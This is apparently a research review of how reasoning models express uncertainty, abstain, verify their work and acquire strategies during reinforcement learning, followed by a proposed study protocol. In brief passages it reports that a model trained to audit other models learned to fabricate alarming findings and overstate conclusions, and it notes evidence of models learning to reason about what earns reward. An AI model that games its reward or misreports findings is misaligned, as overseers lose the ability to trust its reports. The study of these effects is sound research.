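A 1-or-0 reward discourages "I don't know" as a final answer, but it doesn't penalize doubt expressed in the trace before the answer. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, measured how common such doubt is and whether it is associated with correct answers. They collected 15,282 traces from 15 open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, eight of them reasoning models, on three text benchmarks and three that include images. GPT-4o judged whether each trace showed each of nine behaviors.

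For each behavior they calculated what they call Behavioral Lift:

lift = accuracy when the behavior is present − accuracy when it is absent

On the text benchmarks, models were right in 51.4 percent of traces where they expressed uncertainty and 65.3 percent of those where they didn't, a lift of −13.9 points. The table shows six of the nine behaviors. The rates are for MATH-500, and the lifts combine all the models on all the text or image benchmarks.

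| Behavior | Rate, reasoning models | Rate, other models | Lift, text | Lift, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voicing uncertainty | 43.5% | 8.1% | −13.9 | −16.1 |
| Testing alternatives | 42.8% | 12.8% | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Correcting an earlier step | 54.6% | 12.5% | +12.4 | +20.1 |
| Noting what the given information can't settle | 52.6% | 36.8% | +52.7 | +62.0 |
| Using suitable knowledge of the subject | 78.9% | 74.4% | +80.3 | +53.7 |
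| Calibrated confidence (certainty that matches the strength of the reasoning) | 66.1% | 67.9% | +79.6 | +72.2 |

Across the six benchmarks, reasoning models expressed uncertainty three to seven times as often as other models. Longer traces explain only part of this difference, because a gap remained among most traces of similar length. On most benchmarks, both groups showed calibrated confidence about equally often. Nyandwi and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning mostly increases behaviors that have little to do with whether an answer is correct.

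The gap appears before reinforcement learning. In two versions of OLMo 3 trained only on examples, 33.1 percent of the reasoning version's traces contained expressions of uncertainty, compared with 1.0 percent of the other version's. Imitating traces that contain doubt may therefore be enough for a model to learn to express it.

Self-correction has a modest lift overall but seems to matter more once something has gone wrong. Among traces in which the judge found a failure, those with a self-correction ended in a right answer 39 percentage points more often than those without one. On MATH-500, reasoning models reached the right answer in 40.8 percent of traces with a failure, compared with 17.8 percent for the other models. On LogiQA2, a test of logical arguments, the reasoning models did worse than the others, at 11.1 percent compared with 24.5 percent. In a family of vision models, the lift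 of self-correction shrank from 30 points at 2 billion parameters to about 6 points at 32 billion.

### Does voicing doubt make answers worse?

A model that voices doubt mainly on hard problems will have a negative lift even if doubt has no effect. Because of this same selection problem, frequent doubt with no gain in accuracy might look like a utilization deficiency when it isn't one.

Nyandwi and colleagues had Qwen3-4B attempt each of 250 MATH-500 problems eight times, then compared attempts at the same problem that voiced uncertainty with those that didn't. In the reasoning version, accuracy was 0.6 points higher when the trace voiced uncertainty (95 percent interval −2.1 to +3.4). In a similar test with images, it was 1.7 points lower. Neither difference could be distinguished from zero. Only the ordinary text version was still clearly less accurate when it voiced uncertainty, by 9.4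 points.

So the negative lift in reasoning models comes largely from the difficulty of the problems. The test can't rule out a small effect, because about 88 percent of the reasoning model's text attempts were right. On a problem that a model always solves, accuracy is the same with and without doubt, so each such problem pulls the average toward zero.

Combining different models also distorts the lifts. On the image benchmarks, the lift of voiced uncertainty is −30.2 points among reasoning models and −24.8 among the others, but only −16.1 when all models are combined. Reasoning models voice more doubt and get more answers right, so doubt looks less closely tied to errors in the combined data than it is within either group.

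Nyandwi and colleagues also prompted Qwen3-4B's reasoning version to express doubt at every step. Its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 80.2 percent on MATH-500 and from 58.4 to 46.3 percent on a harder set of mathematics problems. A prompt that encouraged calibrated confidence, suitable knowledge and attention to missing information raised accuracy to 90.6 percent on MATH-500 and 62.0 percent on the harder set.

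This shows that constant doubt can do harm, but it is weak evidence about the effect of doubt that a model chooses to voice. The helpful prompt also doesn't isolate the effect of calibration. On MATH-500, it raised accuracy by 5.8 points but raised the share of traces with calibrated confidence by only 3.4 points.

### A calibration label that almost means "right"

The lift of calibrated confidence is suspiciously large. Models were right in 99.6 percent of the text traces that GPT-4o labeled as calibrated. But calibrated confidence should often accompany wrong answers, because a model that writes "this is only a guess" after weak reasoning has expressed appropriate confidence even if its answer is wrong.

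GPT-4o saw the correct answer before it labeled a trace, and it almost never labeled the confidence in a wrong trace as calibrated. It applied that label to 84.7 percent of right text traces and 0.6 percent of wrong ones. Reasoning models expressed uncertainty in 49.7 percent of their wrong text traces, but GPT-4o labeled only 1.0 percent of these models' wrong traces calibrated. At least 48 of every 50 wrong traces that expressed doubt were therefore not labeled calibrated. Some may have been overconfident by the end, but it is hard to believe that nearly all were.

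Nyandwi and colleagues defend the label by pointing to lucky guesses, where the answer is right but the reasoning is flawed. In the text benchmarks, GPT-4o labeled only 3.4 percent of lucky guesses as calibrated, compared with 95.9 percent of traces with sound reasoning, so the label reflects more than whether the answer is right. But GPT-4o also judged whether the reasoning was sound, and it saw the correct answer when making both judgments, so they could easily have influenced each other.

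Comparing attempts at the same problem doesn't remove this bias, because the judge still knew which attempts were right. Calibrated confidence still has an advantage of 30.5 points in that comparison. Agreement between judges doesn't help if they all know the answer. A better test would repeat the labeling with the correct answers hidden and measure how much of the lift remains.

### What is a warning worth to the reader?

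Even an unbiased lift would be the wrong measure of a hedge's value, because a warning can help the reader without making the answer more accurate. A good warning should have a strongly negative lift. In the earlier example of a model that puts 20 of its 30 warnings on wrong answers, a third of the answers with a warning are right, compared with 93 percent of those without one, so the lift is about −60 points. If a model warned about every wrong answer and no right one, the lift would be −100 points.

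By this standard, a lift of −14 points means that voiced doubt is a weak warning of error, not a harmful habit. Doubt appeared in 49.7 percent of the reasoning models' wrong text traces and 34.9 percent of their right ones. A reader who trusted only the traces without doubt would still accept about half of the errors and reject more than a third of the right answers.

Comparing attempts at the same problem suggests that this doubt is a sign of a hard problem more than of a failed attempt. It can still help a user who sees only one answer, since answers to hard problems are more often wrong, but it won't help a program choose the best of eight attempts at the same problem.

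Doubt that users can see may be a somewhat better warning of error. Nyandwi and colleagues also labeled the visible responses of seven frontier models to 198 difficult science questions. The models were right in 51.5 percent of the responses where they expressed uncertainty and 74.6 percent of the rest.

### Questions that have no answer

A model may be unable to answer a question because it doesn't know the answer or because there isn't one. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on *AbstentionBench*, a collection of 20 datasets that includes questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. They found that training for reasoning made models 24 percent worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

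Those models are now old, but *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a similar gap when it compared reasoning models from six families with their ordinary counterparts. Most of the ordinary models did better on questions they should decline than on questions they should answer. The reasoning models did worse on the questions they should decline, and tended to write longer traces for them, even though they identified the missing information early.

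Suppose a problem asks how long a train trip takes and gives the distance but not the speed. A model may write in the second line of its reasoning that the speed is missing, then assume 60 miles per hour and answer "two hours" without mentioning the assumption. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found more generally that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem can be solved but don't abstain when it can't. *TRAPSBench* reports much the same for models that answer questions about videos.

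If models already recognize such questions, a little training might be enough to make them decline. The 2026 study of six families improved abstention by rewarding shorter reasoning, perhaps because the model then has less room to fill the gap with assumptions. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) found that a single training example can change when a reasoning model abstains. These results suggest a production deficiency, since the models can decline such questions but often don't.

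### Does the model not know, or not say?

These failures are harder to separate when a question has an answer, because the model has to judge its own knowledge. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that penalizing errors gives a model a reason to decline but doesn't ensure that it can estimate its chance of being right. Some facts also give a model little basis for that estimate. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

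Moon's experiments help separate the two failures, although they mostly used ordinary models. Moon gave 12 versions of four open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, trivia questions and a stated threshold for answering. At a threshold of 75 percent, the models declined 20 percent of questions. When the prompt also told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", they declined 91 percent. But with that instruction, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent changed the rate by less than one percentage point. The prompt's wording alone can therefore produce a high rate of abstention.

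To find out how well the models could judge their own answers, Moon made them answer every question and then asked them in a new conversation whether the answer was correct. A separate procedure converted the probability they gave to "correct" into a realistic estimate of the chance that the answer was right, and a program withheld any answer whose estimate was below the threshold. The table compares the results of this method with those of the models' own decisions and of perfect knowledge of which answers were right. A right answer earns 1 point, an error earns 0, and declining earns the threshold (0.5 or 0.75). The table shows the points gained per 100 questions over declining them all.

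| Who decides whether to answer | Gain at 50% threshold | Gain at 75% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The model, told to answer or abstain | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| A program using the model's own estimates | 9.2 | 1.2 |
| Perfect knowledge of which answers are right | 23.7 | 11.9 |

At the 50 percent threshold, the models achieved about a tenth of the possible gain. Their own estimates would have been enough for almost four tenths, so they failed partly because they didn't make full use of those estimates. The remaining six tenths would require information the estimates didn't contain. At 75 percent, even the program achieved only a tenth, so the main problem was that the models couldn't identify which answers were safe enough to give.

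These shares are rough. A better way of reading a model's uncertainty might extract more, and the conversion relied on known answers to questions from the same set. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to a harder set at the 75 percent threshold, the program did worse than if it had declined every question.

Telling a model how likely its answer is to be correct may not be enough either. Moon showed the models one of their own answers, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold for answering and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. The larger Qwen3-14B scored 0.46, but it also declined hardly any more answers when the threshold rose.

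Moon's review of earlier work suggests that larger models respond more, but still poorly. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), large models declined more often as the confidence threshold for answering rose, but GPT-4o declined 47 percent of questions even at a threshold of 10 percent. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models declined about equally often whatever the penalty. Their scores improved when the researchers applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence afterward, so that confidence contained information the models hadn't acted on.

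### How useful is a stated percentage?

A model's numerical confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 70 percent of the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence are right. One can judge calibration only over many answers, whereas GPT-4o labeled each trace separately.

Later training can distort these numbers without removing the information they carry. Kalai and colleagues reprint results showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterward. Moon's models went through preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This raised their overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by 9.3 points but hardly changed their accuracy. Their probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as before, so rescaling them could correct much of the overconfidence.

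A model's stated confidence can be well calibrated without being useful. Moon trained three copies of OLMo 3 to state their confidence more accurately, and two of them learned to state 29 percent for about 99 percent of their answers. This brought their stated confidence closer to their average accuracy but gave users almost no help in deciding which answers to trust.

Training a model directly on when to decline also gave fragile results. Moon trained OLMo 3 on examples with thresholds of 50 and 90 percent. The model then answered 31 percent of questions at the 50 percent threshold but only 17 percent at a threshold of 30 percent, where it should have answered more. At 75 percent, it answered 1 percent. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the model answered more than 90 percent of questions.

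## How do strategies appear and spread during training?

Testing a model before and after training can show that it has started to check its work, but not how the change happened. The model may have checked only hard problems from the start, or it may have checked everything for half the training run and then stopped checking easy problems. Psychologists use microgenetic studies to tell such histories apart in children.

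### Watching a strategy while it changes

The "genetic" in the name refers to development and has nothing to do with genes. In 1991, Siegler and Kevin Crowley set out three requirements for such a study:

1. The observations cover the whole period of change, from before it begins until behavior is fairly stable again.
2. The observations are dense compared with the rate of change. If children take up a strategy within a week, one session a month is useless.
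3. Researchers analyze the results trial by trial, to work out what produced the change.

Siegler's 1996 book describes change along five dimensions, which apply to models too.

| Dimension | What it describes | Question about verification |
|---|---|---|
| Path | The order in which a solver takes up strategies | Does a model reread its work before it learns to substitute answers? |
| Rate | How quickly a solver discovers a strategy and adopts it | How much training separates the first check from regular checking? |
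| Breadth | How far a strategy spreads to other problems | Does checking learned in algebra carry over to code? |
| Variability | How much solvers differ from one another | Do ten training runs produce the same kinds of check? |
| Source | What causes the change | Does checking come from the reward, the examples or the problems? |

### A shortcut in addition

Siegler and Jenkins used this design to study nine four- and five-year-olds, selected because they showed no sign of knowing the min strategy (counting up from the larger number). Each child solved about 210 addition problems over about 30 sessions. Seven of the children discovered the strategy, some in the first five sessions and others between the 25th and the 30th. Because the researchers had identified which strategy each child used on every trial, they could find the trial on which each of the seven first used the min strategy.

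Children who discovered the strategy didn't use it regularly until the researchers introduced problems such as 24 + 3, which takes 27 counts starting from one but only three starting from 24. Within two sessions, their use of min rose from 15 to 65 percent of the trials on which they counted. The gain lasted after the researchers went back to ordinary problems such as 7 + 4.

These figures are provisional because they come from a report Siegler wrote in 1988, while the study was still under way. Siegler and Jenkins published the full study in a 1989 book, *How Children Discover New Strategies*.

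The sudden rise suggests that the demanding problems caused it, but the children had also practiced for weeks by then. To separate the two causes, we would have to return each child to the day before the first demanding problem and continue with ordinary problems instead.

### What a checkpoint makes possible

Researchers can train two copies of a model from the same checkpoint, a saved set of the model's parameters from one point in training. One copy continues training on ordinary problems, while the other trains on problems where checking is especially useful. Any difference between the copies that appears reliably over several such pairs of runs must come from the problems.

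Researchers can also test a checkpoint without changing it, since its parameters stay fixed even if it answers 10,000 questions. The 210 problems used to test the children doubled as practice, so the study could not show how the children would have developed without that practice. With a model, researchers can run the free, required and forbidden conditions on separate copies of the same checkpoint.

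A single training run is a sample of one, like a single child. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small Qwen model 60 times on ratings that it gave its own answers. All runs used the same prompts in the same order, but they ended with different personas, from claims of human-like feelings to streams of hyphenated words. Letting a model set its own reward probably exaggerates such differences. But if one run learns to check answers by substituting them and another by rereading them, a researcher who studied only one run could mistake a chance result for a general pattern.

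Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, tracked a mix of strategies through training. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviors, automatically summarized the strategy in each of 81,000 transcripts, and sorted the summaries into 14 types. When they based the reward on one investigation at a time, the model learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. Rewards based on comparing two investigations of the same target were more robust. The model also needed to practice on targets without hidden behaviors, or it raised too many false alarms.

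### What is lost between checkpoints

The table shows an invented training run in which half of the problems are easy and half are hard.

| Updates so far | Easy problems checked | Hard problems checked | All problems checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 200 | 85% | 90% | 87.5% |
| 400 | 30% | 85% | 57.5% |
| 600 | 10% | 80% | 45% |

The model first learned to check every problem, and then learned when not to. A researcher who saved only the first and last checkpoints would miss the first stage and conclude that the model had simply learned to check hard problems, while one who stopped after 200 updates would conclude that it had learned to check everything. A developer who wanted the model to learn sooner when not to check would need to know that this happens as a second step.

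Short phases are easy to miss. If checkpoints are 200 updates apart, a strategy that lasts for 50 updates has a 75 percent chance of falling between two of them.

Saving more checkpoints takes storage and testing them takes compute, but reinforcement learning already produces a dense record, because the model trains by attempting problems. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026), for example, used 100 updates per run, with 16 questions per update and eight attempts per question, for a total of 12,800 attempts. Labeling these attempts by strategy would show roughly when a strategy first appeared. But because the questions changed with every update, measuring how often the model used the strategy would still require a fixed set of test problems.

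There is some evidence that widely spaced checkpoints are enough. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* reports that the main component of the change in a model's parameters grows linearly, so that early checkpoints predict later performance. But steady change in the parameters can produce a fairly sudden change in behavior. For example, if the log-odds of checking rise steadily from −6 to 6 over a run, the checking rate goes from 0.2 to 99.8 percent, and the rise from 10 to 90 percent takes only 37 percent of the run.

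### A dip before the improvement

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an early checkpoint can be misleading. The study used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. The examples were 20,480 long reasoning traces on mathematics problems, all ending in the right answer.

After one pass through the examples, the model Qwen3-14B was better at mathematics, only slightly better at some other tasks, and worse at others. After eight passes, its score had risen from 37.5 to 55.1 percent on a programming test and from 44.1 to 63.3 percent on a graduate-level science test. Several models got worse on other subjects before improving on them. A researcher who stopped after the first pass would have concluded that what a model learns from mathematical reasoning carries over poorly to other subjects.

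During training, the traces lengthened sharply at first and then gradually shortened, and the longest traces tended to coincide with the worst performance. Ren and colleagues also searched the programming and science traces for signs of backtracking, self-verification and switches of strategy. Traces from early checkpoints often followed one unproductive path after another. As performance recovered, correct responses contained more self-verification, and later checkpoints reached higher accuracy with shorter traces and less needless exploration.

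This looks like a model that first learns to imitate long reasoning and only later learns to use it. But self-verification could also rise among correct responses because the set of problems the model solves changes. Suppose an early checkpoint solves 100 easy problems and checks its work on 20 of them, while a later one also solves 50 hard problems and checks its work on 40 of those. The share of correct responses that include checking rises from 20 to 40 percent, even if the early checkpoint checked its work on hard problems just as often but got them wrong. Following the same problems through every checkpoint, whether or not the model solves them, would rule this out. The labels also came from fixed rules for spotting cues in the text, so a change in wording can produce wrong labels.

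Ren and colleagues also tested breadth by training models on traces from the number game Countdown. These traces contain plenty of backtracking and verification but almost no other mathematics.

| Model | Test | Before training | After Countdown traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2024 | 14.7% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | Graduate-level science | 44.1% | 53.0% |
| InternLM2.5-20B | AIME 2024 | 1.7% | 2.3% |
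| InternLM2.5-20B | Graduate-level science | 20.9% | 25.3% |

Qwen3-14B scored higher on the AIME after training on reasoning traces from the game than after training on 20,480 mathematics solutions with the reasoning traces removed, which gave a score of 17.0 percent. Some problem-solving habits must have carried over from the game, plausibly checking and backtracking. InternLM gained much less from the same traces. This difference fits Ren and colleagues' suggestion that weaker models copy the length of the reasoning without learning the procedures.

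### Does shorter reasoning mean that a model has mastered a task?

Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, report a similar rise and fall under reinforcement learning. Traces grew longer as accuracy improved, then became shorter while accuracy held steady. The trained models did about as well with their reasoning turned off. Singh and colleagues compare this to a popular scheme in which a learner goes from not knowing that they lack a skill to using it without thinking.

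The evidence for a sequence of stages is weak. Singh and colleagues trained for 100 iterations and describe analyzing the models every 50, which would give three checkpoints per run. Three points can show a peak, but they can't establish four phases. The main curve also combines several models and tasks, so it could mislead in the same way as the averaged solution times Siegler studied. If one model's traces double in length early and another's double late, the average rises gradually even though neither model's did.

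Performance on other tasks also began to fall rapidly once the traces began to shrink. In the study by Ren and colleagues, by contrast, shorter traces came with better performance on other subjects. The same curve of trace length can therefore accompany either broad learning or narrow specialization, so a developer who used it to decide when to stop training could stop at the wrong time. Trace length also doesn't show whether a shorter trace contains fewer checks, briefer checks or just less repetition.

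In *A Small Math Model*, the researchers built the network themselves, so they know exactly which strategies are in use. Roussel Rahman and Jeff Shrager, who built the first simulation of children's strategy choices with Siegler, gave a small network sums of two numbers from 1 to 5. The network can recall an answer or count on its fingers. It chooses according to the entropy of its possible answers, which measures how widely the probability is spread:

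entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

If the network's probabilities for 3 + 4 are 40 percent for 7 and 30 percent each for 4 and 5, the entropy is about 1.6. If they are 95 percent for 7 and 5 percent for 6, the entropy is about 0.3. When the entropy is too high, the network counts instead, then trains on the result.

Over 50,000 training cycles, finger counting rose to a peak, then went through several smaller peaks and gradually fell to zero as recall improved. Early on, the network tended to answer 3 + 4 with 3, 4 or the next number, 5. By the end, it almost always answered 7.

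Rahman and Shrager also trained the network several times, varying when they introduced addition. When they introduced it before the network could count reliably, counting errors interfered with learning to add, although further training soon overcame this. A model that learns from its own checks could have the same problem if it starts to rely on them before they are accurate. But we can't learn from this network how a strategy first appears, because Rahman and Shrager supplied the strategies and the rule for switching between them. They plan to study strategy discovery later.

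### Change that behavior doesn't show

A strategy might also develop inside a model before it affects any answer. Lam-Muir (2026), in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development*, looked for this in a network with 30 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Each question named a starting point and a chain of relations to follow, such as a person's mother's employer. One version of the network got the questions as abstract symbols and another as English-like sentences. Both learned chains of two relations, then three, and so on, moving to longer chains when they got more than 95 percent of new questions right.

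Learning three-relation chains took 70 passes through the training data with symbols and 13,055 with sentences. The network that learned from sentences then needed only eight more passes to master chains of four. During the first 13,055 passes, it never got more than 3 of 40 four-relation questions right, and at the end of them it got none. Lam-Muir concludes that behavior alone can't show whether the ability to handle longer chains was already developing unseen during those passes or developed in the final eight.

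Probes found faint signs of answers that the network couldn't yet give, though nothing shows that the network used this information. On questions that the sentence version had not yet answered correctly, a probe identified the right answer from the activations 5.6 percent of the time, compared with 2.5 percent for an untrained network and 4.8 percent for a guess based on how common each answer was. With symbols, the probe was right 10.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.6 percent for both baselines.

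Lam-Muir then wanted to track this signal across checkpoints but found that it couldn't be done properly. The probe covered only questions the network still got wrong, so questions dropped out as the network learned them. A rise or fall in the signal could therefore reflect a change in the network or a change in the questions, and no fixed set of questions was large enough to separate the two.

A study of verification could have the same problem. Suppose researchers train a probe to detect errors on problems where a model doesn't yet check its work. Once the model starts to check the obvious errors, only subtle ones remain in the unchecked problems, and the probe will seem to get worse even if the model's internal signs of error are just as clear. Researchers could avoid this by planting the same errors at every checkpoint and measuring the signal on all of them, whether or not the model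 checks.

Dense observation also creates false alarms. Lam-Muir used a program, chosen in advance, to classify learning curves, and it labeled the four-relation results a gradual climb although they were flat. The program relied heavily on the highest score among 1,643 observations. A network guessing at random among the 40 possible answers would get at least 3 of 40 questions right about 8 percent of the time, or about 130 times in 1,643. One high score in a long series is therefore no evidence that a strategy has appeared.

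### Which strategies does reinforcement learning favor?

Observing a change doesn't explain it. Soubki and colleagues show that an equation from evolutionary biology, which George Price published in 1970, also describes how a trait spreads in a model. For a trait that one can identify from the text, such as whether an attempt contains a check, it is

change in the trait's frequency = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is 1 for an attempt with the trait and 0 for one without it, and ω is the attempt's probability after an update divided by its probability before. Cov is covariance. It is positive when attempts with the trait tend to become more likely, and the trait then spreads, whether or not the developer meant to reward it.

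Suppose a model checks 20 percent of its attempts at a problem and gets 60 percent of those right, compared with 50 percent of the others. If an update makes every right attempt 10 percent more likely, it makes every wrong one about 11 percent less likely, because the probabilities must add up to 1. The checking rate then rises from 20 to 20.3 percent. Hundreds of such updates can make checking routine.

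A trait can spread without causing the success. If most real checks begin with "let me verify", the phrase will spread along with them. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking. They tested the equation on a small Qwen model that solved arithmetic problems with hints from a user, some of which were wrong. The reward depended only on whether the answer was right, but training also changed how much wrong hints swayed the model, and the equation closely tracked that change.

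A helpful strategy can also become rarer. In the next example, a model checks half of its shaky first drafts and none of its sound ones. The update again makes correct attempts 10 percent more likely.

| Kind of attempt | Share before | Answers that are right | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound draft, no check | 50% | 80% | 52.8% |
| Shaky draft, checked | 25% | 40% | 24.2% |
| Shaky draft, not checked | 25% | 20% | 23.1% |

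Checking doubles the model's accuracy on shaky drafts, and training raises the rate at which the model checks them from 50 to 51.2 percent. The overall checking rate still falls from 25 to 24.2 percent because the model writes fewer shaky drafts. Someone who tracked only the overall rate would think that training discouraged checking, even though the model had become better at choosing when to check.

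The Price equation can't forecast a training run by itself, since calculating ω requires the model from after the update. Forecasting requires assumptions about how rewards change probabilities. A simple one, borrowed from models of evolution, is

change in p = η × p × (1 − p) × (success with the strategy − success without it)

where p is the strategy's frequency and η sets the size of the update. A strategy that improves success by 20 points spreads about 25 times as fast when the model uses it half the time as when it uses it 1 percent of the time. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes such patterns as "rich-get-richer dynamics". *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), which studies how training can make a model's strategies collapse, derives a more detailed equation in which an attempt's probability also changes in proportion to how likely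 it already is.

Chance can determine whether a rare strategy appears in a training run. If a model substitutes its answer back into the equation once in 10,000 attempts, it has a 28 percent chance of never doing so in a run of 12,800 attempts. Two runs from the same starting point could therefore differ simply because the model happened to try substitution early in one of them.

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more common in training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) calls it Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework predicts that making training more varied without adding compute favors strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as reasoning about what earns reward.

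An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, helps explain why. In it, a strategy's spread depends on how well it works at first, how quickly it improves with practice, and how far practice on one task carries over to others. For example, a general strategy such as substitution might compete with a trick that works for only one kind of problem. If training covers only that kind, each gets the full benefit of practice, say 1 unit. If the developer divides the same training among ten kinds, each kind's trick gets 0.1 units. For each kind, substitution also gets 0.1 units from direct practice. If 30 percent of practice carries over, it gets another 0.03 from each of the other nine kinds, for a total of 0.37, almost four times as much as any one trick.

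If this is right, varied training should favor general habits of checking over checks that suit a single format, but it could equally favor a general habit of writing what graders like. *Physics of RL* presents its model as untested and lists unrealistic assumptions, including that practice with one strategy never improves the other. The evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. Højmark and colleagues found the effect in o3, but *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) could not reproduce it in the open model Olmo 3.

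### Children's strategies and the winner's advantage

Siegler's simulation predicts more lasting variety than the simple equation for reinforcement learning, because it chooses each strategy in proportion to its strength. If strength were just the success rate, a strategy that succeeds 90 percent of the time would settle at 60 percent of trials, and one that succeeds 60 percent of the time would settle at 40 percent. Under the reinforcement learning equation, the better strategy's share keeps growing until it has almost completely replaced the other.

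Children keep several strategies for years, and models may too if different strategies work best on different problems and the model can tell those problems apart. But training on a narrow set of problems does little to preserve a second way of checking, which the model will need later when the first one fails.

Siegler also gave new strategies "novelty points", a temporary bonus that fades as the simulation learns how well they work. Without this bonus, a new strategy would rarely be tried because it has no record of success. Training that rewards only right answers has no such bonus, so a promising kind of check may disappear if it fails on its first few tries. Children's reliance on slower methods also helps them recover from a bad start. Siegler's simulation of multiplication got 8 × 9 wrong on eight of its first ten tries, but it could still correct itself because it didn't depend on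 memory alone.

Neither theory explains where a new strategy comes from. Siegler described this as perhaps the most conspicuous gap in the simulations, and the Price equation covers only traits that some attempts already show. For this reason, Siegler and Jenkins studied the trials just before each child's discovery. With a complete record of a model's practice attempts, researchers could study the attempts just before its first successful check by substitution. They could then rerun training many times from the last checkpoint before that success to see how often the model finds the strategy again.

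## What would a complete study look like, and what could spoil it?

A complete study would measure when a model checks its work and expresses doubt, what effect each has, and how both change during training. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have run one, so this protocol is a proposal. Its parts come from studies of children and from separate experiments on models.

### Problems that separate error, cost and stakes

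Whether a check is worthwhile depends on the chance that the draft is wrong, the cost of the check and the value of a right answer. In many benchmarks, the problems that models most often get wrong also take the longest to check. If a model checks those problems less than easy ones, one can't tell whether it misjudged its chance of error or sensibly avoided long checks. The study therefore needs problems of four kinds, such as these:

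| | Short check | Long check |
|---|---|---|
| Low chance of error | Find two factors of 77 | Find the largest of 200 numbers |
| High chance of error | Find two factors of a very long number | Count the words with a double letter in a long text |

Factors can be hard to find, but a single multiplication confirms them. The only way to check a count is to count again.

A study can vary the stakes while keeping the problem the same. In one version of the prompt, the user is just curious, and in another of the same length, the user is about to place a large order based on the answer.

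Researchers should measure the chance of error on the model itself, because people are poor judges of what a model finds hard. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions chosen to be easy for people. People and models tended to struggle with different kinds of question (their accuracy across 19 kinds had a rank correlation of −0.64). For example, people did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while counting objects in pictures was easy for people but among the hardest kinds for models.

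The chance of error also falls as a model learns, so the set should include some problems far beyond the first checkpoint's ability. Otherwise, none will be hard for the last checkpoint.

### The protocol

1. Write 50 problems of each kind, each in a low-stakes and a high-stakes version. Give every problem a twin that leaves out a necessary detail, so that the right response is to point out what is missing.
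2. Have the model attempt each version 25 times with no instruction about checking, 25 times with a required check and 25 times with checks forbidden. The twins need only the free condition.
3. Let the model hedge freely in every condition. After each response, ask how likely the answer is to be right. If the model declined to answer, ask for its best guess first.
4. Plant errors in drafts and count how many the model repairs when it has to check.
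5. Have judges label the checks and hedges without knowing the right answer, the condition or the checkpoint.
6. Repeat all of this at eight checkpoints, and in more than one training run if possible.

With the follow-up questions in step 3, the study doesn't need to require or forbid hedging. A best guess shows what the model would have lost or gained by answering. The stated probability shows whether the model had grounds for a warning it didn't give. Because these questions come after the response, they can't affect it. Leaving the model free to hedge also shows whether a check improves its warnings even when its answer stays the same.

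To keep the judges blind, researchers would have to remove any sentence in which a trace repeats the instruction to check. The judges should also label both right and wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models hedged, by expressing doubt or offering alternatives, in 39 percent of the failures they examined, compared with 14 percent for Google's and 7 percent for OpenAI's. But they labeled only wrong answers, so they couldn't tell whether the models hedged more when they were wrong. Two judges agreed well on what had caused the errors, but the first found hedging in 19 percent of all the failures and the second in 13 percent.

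Required checks make traces longer, so some runs will reach the model's output limit before they produce an answer. In *Humanity's First Exam*, this happened in 2 percent of the attempts by Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model. If researchers count these runs as wrong answers, checking will look harmful when the limit caused the failures. They should report these runs separately and set the limit high enough to make them rare.

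Steps 1 to 3 require 40,000 attempts per checkpoint (30,000 at the ordinary problems and 10,000 at the twins), or 320,000 for all eight. That is a lot, but Kelly and colleagues collected about 170,000 across all the models and settings they tried.

### How many attempts, and how many problems?

*Humanity's First Exam* shows that a single attempt can hide a model's inconsistency. Its questions come in families of four similar versions. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on one try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each version in a family four times. The average for the same five models was 86 percent.

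A small gap between models on a single try can become a large one under this standard. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on whole families.

Some drop is inevitable when a single wrong answer in 16 attempts counts as a failure. A model with a 97 percent chance of being right on each attempt would get all 16 right only 0.97¹⁶, or 61 percent, of the time. The best models did much better than that because their errors were concentrated on a few questions. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed on all six of its recorded attempts, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right.

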